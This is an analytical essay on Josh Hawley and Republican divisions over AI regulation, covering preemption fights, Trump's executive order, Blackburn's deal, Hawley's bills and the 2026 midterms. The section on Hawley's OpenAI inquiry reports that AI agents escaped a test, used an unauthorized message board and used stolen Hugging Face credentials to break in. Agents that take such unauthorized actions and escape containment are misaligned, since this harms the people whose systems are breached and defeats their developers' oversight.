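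Blackburn supported state laws conditionally, saying in a statement that states should keep their power "until" Congress passed "federally preemptive" laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. She told the Senate that the states had acted on AI while Congress had not. Her argument no longer applies once Congress starts protecting children and musicians, whereas a states'-rights conservative like Greene would still object to federal preemption.

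Bannon is closer to Hawley in outlook. He told Nguyen that he was not against AI but against "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people", whom he named as Altman, Musk, Amodei and Sacks. Hawley also worries about a few people holding so much power. Both men talk about workers too. In January 2026, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, White House correspondent for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, described the populists on Bannon's show as one of several groups competing for Trump's attention on AI. She said they wanted to protect jobs and had united with two other coalitions against the "tech accelerationists" around Andreessen (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*).

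Bannon wants stricter rules for the most powerful AI systems than Hawley's current bills would impose. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter, obtained by Axios, urging the president to test and approve such models before their release. That is closer to the licensing Hawley proposed in 2023 than to his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which sets no standard that models must pass. Bannon also supports a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), while Hawley's bill calls only for a list of options.

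Hawley and Bannon also address different people. The letter asks Trump to act, but a future president could reverse an order Trump signed. Hawley wants a statute, which would last longer but needs votes from Democrats and from Republicans who find Bannon off-putting. After the vote, Bannon called Cruz "the biggest loser" and insulted him in ruder terms. On his podcast, he has called Amodei, Musk and Altman horsemen of the apocalypse, Salon (2025) reported. Hawley's warnings about transhumanism can sound similar, but his 2026 essay calls AI a tool, which is a better starting point for writing legislation with someone like Blumenthal.

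Bannon could get his listeners to call the Senate, and Hawley could vote and offer amendments there. In June 2025 both only needed to stop a bill, so their differences over what should replace it didn't matter, though they would if Congress took up a federal approval system.

### The defense bill

The moratorium's supporters tried again within five months. On November 17, 2025, reports emerged that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Trump publicly backed the idea the next day, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members often try to attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own.

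The defense bill does not go through reconciliation, so this route did not require the awkward link to broadband money. But unlike a reconciliation bill, the defense bill would ordinarily need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so Republicans would have needed Democrats as well as their own dissenters. Thune called the proposal "controversial" and said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights".

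Hawley opposed the push to block state AI laws, along with Bannon and Paul. UnHerd (2025) also named the Republican governors DeSantis and Sanders as opponents. PBS had reported that a majority of Republican governors signed Sanders's letter against Cruz's version that summer, and she thanked Blackburn for "leading the charge". Governors like DeSantis and Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, were harder for the White House to dismiss than Democrats or advocacy groups.

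In early December House leaders left the measure out of the defense bill. Semafor attributed this to division among Republicans. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, admitted that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it but said leaders were looking for another, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian publication. Hawley said that Big Tech and Silicon Valley were driving much of the interest in the measure.

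Hawley also told Fox News that he agreed with people who wanted Congress to create one standard, and that Congress could start by banning chatbots for minors. But he meant a minimum standard that states could exceed, which would not satisfy Sacks.

### Trump's order and the Republican states

After Congress had refused twice, Trump turned to an executive order. He displayed the signed document, Executive Order 14365, in the Oval Office on December 11, 2025, with Cruz and Sacks beside him. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and required the Commerce Department to list the laws the department considered a problem. States with AI laws also risked restrictions on broadband money and other grants. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) carries an Associated Press account of these terms.

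An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration would have to persuade a court that a particular law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had not passed the comprehensive AI statute that would make such a conflict easiest to show. The threat to funding could work sooner, because a state legislature might drop a bill to avoid risking its grants. Cruz had used the same kind of pressure in June, and Republican-led states with large rural populations had as much reason to fear it as California did.

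The White House softened the threat by saying it would not go after laws that protected children and consumers or prevented fraud. That would spare many of the laws that Sanders and Blackburn had defended, if the administration and the states agreed on which laws qualified. The promise was less useful to Republican legislators who wanted to regulate how employers use AI or require developers to plan for a catastrophe.

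Six months later, the order had not stopped states from pursuing AI laws. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money. State legislators, Republicans among them, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. In Illinois, lawmakers of both parties voted almost unanimously to make developers of the largest models hire independent auditors. Legislators had become more cautious, however, and were writing narrower bills than their earlier attempts at broad AI laws, some of which governors had vetoed as too hard on the industry. The order may have added to that caution, but the shift to narrower bills started before it.

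### Blackburn's trade

Meanwhile, Blackburn began to negotiate the exchange her July 2025 statement had implied. In March 2026 she published a draft bill that combined preemption with protections for children and creators, according to Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. The draft would have overridden fewer state laws than the White House's framework that month. Lawyers at Steptoe noted that it left generally applicable laws in place and included preemption only in particular parts of the bill.

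By June she was leading talks with the White House. She wanted the Kids Online Safety Act, age checks and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voices and faces. In return, the federal government would override some state AI laws. Her spokesperson told Axios that this was not "blanket pre-emption". The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* says the package would block state AI rules for three years. But the Axios report it cites gives that figure for a rival House bill, so it is unclear how long the package would block them.

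The trade would have given Blackburn laws she had sought for years, and it offered the White House the support of the senator who had done most to defeat the moratorium. Other conservatives were wary. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes an unnamed conservative leader who had reservations about the preemption terms but called the package the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of the populist revolt. The deal could have split Hawley's allies. Parents' groups might have accepted it in return for strong enough child-safety provisions, but governors would have lost power and Bannon would have won no concessions on the most powerful models.

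Cruz had influence over this deal too, because his committee would choose which AI bills to advance. In August his own aides were unsure what he would do with Blackburn's agreement, according to a Politico report described in Gizmodo's *The Future of AI Is in Ted Cruz’s Hands Now*. By September Senate negotiators had a broader draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would have let Washington block unsafe models and given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, but would also have overridden state laws. That week Hawley was pressing congressional leaders for a vote on his own bill with Blumenthal, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

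This offer was much harder for the populist right to refuse than Cruz's 2025 offer. Hawley, Bannon, Blackburn and the governors could all oppose a bare ban on state laws without agreeing on anything else. A federal power to block dangerous models would go further than Hawley's testing bill and give Bannon much of what he had asked Trump for, but the states would lose authority to regulate AI.

Blackburn will not be in the Senate much longer to help settle the terms. Knox (2026) reported in *Marsha Blackburn wins Tennessee gubernatorial race* that she won the election for governor in November 2026. She will succeed Bill Lee and lead a state whose AI laws she has both defended and offered to limit.

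## Hawley's means of influence and their limits

Blackburn is leaving the Senate, but Hawley, whom Missouri reelected in 2024, holds his seat until January 2031. He has never been in his party's Senate leadership or chaired a full committee. He has held hearings, written bills with Democrats, tried to win over the White House and warned Republicans that voters would punish them. These efforts have drawn a lot of attention, but none of his AI bills has become law.

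### Hearings and inquiries

Hawley chairs two subcommittees, which lets him pick a subject and question witnesses about it in public, even if his party's leaders would rather talk about something else. In September 2025 he used his Judiciary subcommittee to hear testimony from Adam Raine's father and other parents. The next month he introduced the GUARD Act at a press conference with bereaved parents present (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). The Democrats Blumenthal, Warner and Chris Murphy joined him as cosponsors, as did Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama. The testimony probably helped the bill more than any argument about transhumanism could have, since few senators would want to vote against those parents.

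His other subcommittee, under the Homeland Security Committee, covers disaster management. On September 10, 2026, he used it to open an investigation into OpenAI. The company had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and data. Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). He called it reckless that the company had kept testing after it detected the models misbehaving.

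He had good evidence for that charge, but it came from OpenAI's own report of August 26. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, using an unauthorized message board and going online without permission. The company says it did not understand the implications. It resumed its cybersecurity tests in July after rebuilding the affected service, and the agents soon had access to the message board again. Between July 10 and 12 they found and used Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI's security staff did not notice unusual activity until July 19.

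OpenAI responded to Hawley's inquiry by pointing to this report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). His letter could still lead a company to release internal records it would not otherwise publish, but unlike a subpoena, it doesn't oblige anyone to answer. Hawley was also one of several politicians who reacted that week to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wrote to Altman on the same day as Hawley.

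Hawley then held a hearing on rogue agents on September 30. He invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Altman could therefore skip public questioning without OpenAI losing access to Hawley's colleagues.

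At a hearing that Hawley had called, the Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stayed closer to Trump's position than to Hawley's. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to remain competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China. Ashley Moody of Florida was closer to Hawley, asking the witnesses about fraud, harm to children and ways to make companies report incidents. The Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, so Hawley had more support from them than from his own party.

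### The bill on AI agents

Hawley used the hearing to promote a new bill. He argued that agents are products, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Existing hacking law may not apply to those people. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard written for human culprits. A company whose agent breaks into a bank unprompted may not have intended the break-in.

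The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Murphy announced the next day, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's main provisions. Operators who knowingly let an agent recklessly cause damage could face criminal charges and lawsuits. So could developers who knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking but failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Federal and state attorneys general could bring the cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

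The developers of the strongest models could hardly deny knowing that their agents can hack, now that several of them have disclosed break-ins. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the precautions were reasonable. OpenAI would have had some trouble showing that its precautions were, since its staff saw warning signs in May. But "should have known" is a low standard for a crime, and a small developer might not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable. Ohm preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage however careful it was. That would be harsher on careful companies in civil cases, but it would avoid disputes over what the company knew.

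It isn't certain that Hawley and Murphy formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they had. Roll Call described it as "upcoming" legislation the same day, and Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said only that the senators had "announced" it. His office had used "introducing" for the GUARD Act, so it is safer to assume that they had published a plan but not yet filed it. Either way, they have little time to pass it, because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse.

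### Waiting for a vote

The GUARD Act has the same deadline, although it has gone further than any of Hawley's other AI bills. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in April 2026. Cruz, the Senate's main advocate of the light-touch approach, sits on that committee, so even he was willing to restrict chatbots for children. The full Senate has not yet voted on the bill. The committee's unanimous vote doesn't oblige the majority leader to schedule one, and the House would also have to pass the bill.

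House Republicans were less eager. After a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a social media addiction case in March, Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and said it was time to act on chatbots. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican in the House, said it was not "the bombshell that everyone thinks that it is", according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*. The article describes a split between Republicans who want to make platforms liable for harm to children and others who prefer transparency rules and parental controls.

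Hawley's bill on dangerous systems, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has had less success. In September he and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on it. Solender quotes them as arguing that swarms of agents breaking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Their timing was good because AI was being widely discussed in Washington, but Trump had just called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

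Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, agreed with Trump that the fears were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He planned no action before the House recessed until after the election, but he did not rule out an eventual law, saying that week that "we may need to do something".

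Thune was more open. He said guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me", but urged a "light touch" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Thune had his own bill, though, which limited how much this helped Hawley. He was writing it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Cruz was working on it too. It would make the leading developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. As majority leader, Thune would probably schedule his own bill before Hawley's, and he doubted that even his own would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, didn't expect any AI bill to get a vote in the short time before the recess.

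On September 29 Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House, where the executives signed safety commitments. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", so a company that broke them would risk embarrassment but no fine. Hawley held his hearing the next day, and Democrats there praised his call for liability. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) summarizes a Politico report that Hawley has rebuilt alliances on technology that frayed after he voted against certifying Biden's election in January 2021. He needed those Democrats to reach 60 votes in the Senate, but they couldn't schedule a vote while Republicans controlled the calendar.

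### Hawley and the White House

In public, Hawley tends to praise part of what the administration is doing and then ask for more. In a four-page framework for AI legislation published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to protect households from higher power bills and left the dispute over copyrighted training data to the courts. It also favored overriding state laws, a step Hawley had fought twice in 2025. He still said there was "a lot to work with" in the framework, particularly on children's safety, according to Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"*.

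The framework didn't settle how to protect children or how far to override the states, and Republicans disagreed about both. Kratsios said the White House wanted Congress to send Trump a bill that year. The framework was vague enough that Hawley could honestly support that goal and keep fighting over the bill's contents without saying the president was wrong.

He took the same approach to testing in September. He said he was glad the administration was doing some of it informally, and that he would like to "put a little more process around it". That is mild wording for a bill with heavy daily fines. It lets Trump accept the idea without admitting a mistake, but puts hardly any pressure on him. Axios describes Hawley as a potential presidential candidate in 2028, and a Republican with that ambition has a reason not to quarrel with Trump.

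The White House has since moved a long way toward government oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration's new AI task force gave the leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also write that a Democratic bill requiring approval before an advanced model is released would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Hawley's own testing bill doesn't go as far as the Democratic one.

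Hawley probably deserves little of the credit for Trump's change of course. He had been asking for federal testing for a year, but Bannon and his fellow signatories had asked Trump to require approval before release, which is closer to what they got. The break-ins also gave Trump reasons of his own, including that some of the hacked websites belonged to the government.

### Campaign money and Republican candidates

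Hawley has also tried to change what Republicans think will help them win. In 2026 he told the Financial Times that his party should refuse support from super PACs backed by technology founders and large companies, because the donors expect lighter rules on AI in return. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts to help or attack candidates. One of the biggest, Leading the Future, said it had secured $140 million. More than half of that came from Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $50 million, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million.

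A candidate would find it hard to follow Hawley's advice fully, because a super PAC buys its own advertisements and doesn't need permission from the candidate it supports. Republicans could disown the help but couldn't stop it, and one who disowned it might worry that the money would go to an opponent. Hawley's demand works better as a way to make such support embarrassing.

The Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026) lists some Republicans who were already campaigning on Hawley's side of the issue by June. DeSantis called the administration's effort to override state laws "bad policy" and "even worse politics", days after Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton was one of several prominent candidates who promised to take on Big Tech. They didn't necessarily take these positions from Hawley. DeSantis has a state government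 to defend, and attorneys general have been investigating technology companies for years, as Hawley did in Missouri.

### What the midterms can prove

In March, Hawley warned that "we will be punished" if lawmakers let technology companies disregard voters. In November, Republicans lost both houses of Congress and were defeated in states they normally win easily. Those losses fit his prediction, but they would also fit many others. Jason Williamson, who runs an AI startup, told Newsweek that the midterms, like every election, were about the economy (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

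Newsweek's AI scores for every member of Congress can be used to count the technology's defeated supporters, but that count can't prove they lost because of AI. In a bad year for Republicans, many who liked AI would have lost even if no voter had cared about it. A fair test would compare them with Republicans who wanted to restrict AI and ran in similar places. If both groups lost equally often, AI probably made little difference.

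At least two Republicans who took the popular side on data centers lost anyway. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, stopped approving data center projects in September, saying that "Texans must come first". He lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026). Mike Rogers, who had backed a moratorium, lost his Senate race in Michigan. The issue may still have mattered to voters. Hinojosa also promised a halt, and her campaign called Abbott's "a scam" that he would probably lift after the election, which he did. Texans who disliked data centers could reasonably have preferred Hinojosa because she seemed more sincere.

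Local ballot measures are better evidence because they concern only data centers. The article reprinted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page reports that voters used them to reject projects and support limits on construction. These results support what Hawley says about towns like Festus. They are much weaker evidence of whether voters want federal tests for dangerous models or a new right to sue, since someone can oppose a noisy data center next door without having a view on either.

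### The data center moratorium

A week after the election, Hawley posted a list of things Senate Republicans should do in the six weeks before they lost their majority, including defunding Planned Parenthood, suspending the gas tax and imposing a moratorium on data centers. He was the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, according to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026). When the independent senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national pause in March, Hawley had said only that it "gets at" people's worries about electricity and water.

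Hawley and Sanders would lift their moratoriums on different terms. Sanders and the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted construction to wait while lawmakers worked on rules for AI. Hawley's spokesperson said his moratorium would last until Congress passed a bill of rights "giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases". He could therefore lift it without any new rule on chatbots or dangerous models. But that guarantee would be hard to keep if it covered every increase, because fuel prices and storm damage also raise electricity rates.

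Hawley has some possible allies. Roger Marshall, a Republican from Kansas, said in July that he would support local moratoriums. Raphael Warnock, a Democrat from Georgia, wants one for his state. Neither proposal is for a national halt. Warner, Hawley's partner on the layoffs bill, called the Sanders proposal "idiocy". The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a real problem but that a nationwide moratorium was "a blunt and economically costly response". He would rather make developers pay the extra costs of supplying them.

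A bill by Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, would have made technology companies pay for the power generation and infrastructure their data centers need. Trump said he would have signed it, but Democrats blocked it in the Senate. Hawley's own bill, from September, was narrower and would end special tax breaks for large technology companies that build data centers in low-income areas. The Senate failed to pass even Husted's bill, so it is very unlikely to stop data center construction nationwide in the last six weeks of this Congress. Hawley's call for a halt makes more sense as a way to put himself on record before the next Congress.

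### After the Republicans lose the Senate

When Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, Hawley will lose both his subcommittee chairs and will no longer decide what the subcommittees investigate or when they hold hearings. He can still write to companies and question witnesses, but an executive who declined to appear when Hawley was chairman will have even less reason to answer his letters. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the disaster management subcommittee, said at the September hearing that voluntary commitments were not enough, so the subcommittee may well continue to examine the issue.

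Some of the new bills may overtake Hawley's. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious proposals for the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. That is a large change from September, when Stan reported that the Senate negotiators' draft combined a power to block models with a provision overriding state laws. Hawley had wanted federal rules that left states free to go further, but he did not write any of these bills.

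Celeste Maloy, a congresswoman from Utah, rather than Hawley, is the Republican backer of the SAFE AI Act, one of the three. She is working on it with the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, quotes Maloy as saying that the bill gives companies clear rules, brings in "an outside set of eyes" and leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. She makes the case without attacking Silicon Valley's elite, which might appeal to Republicans who find Hawley's language too hostile to business.

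The bill is still a draft in the House, and any version of it would need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will need some Republican votes, and Hawley is an obvious senator to ask because he has written AI bills with Blumenthal, Durbin, Warner and Murphy. He may find it easier to get a floor vote from a Democratic majority leader than he did from Thune. But he would still have to persuade other Republicans, and Trump would have to sign the bill.
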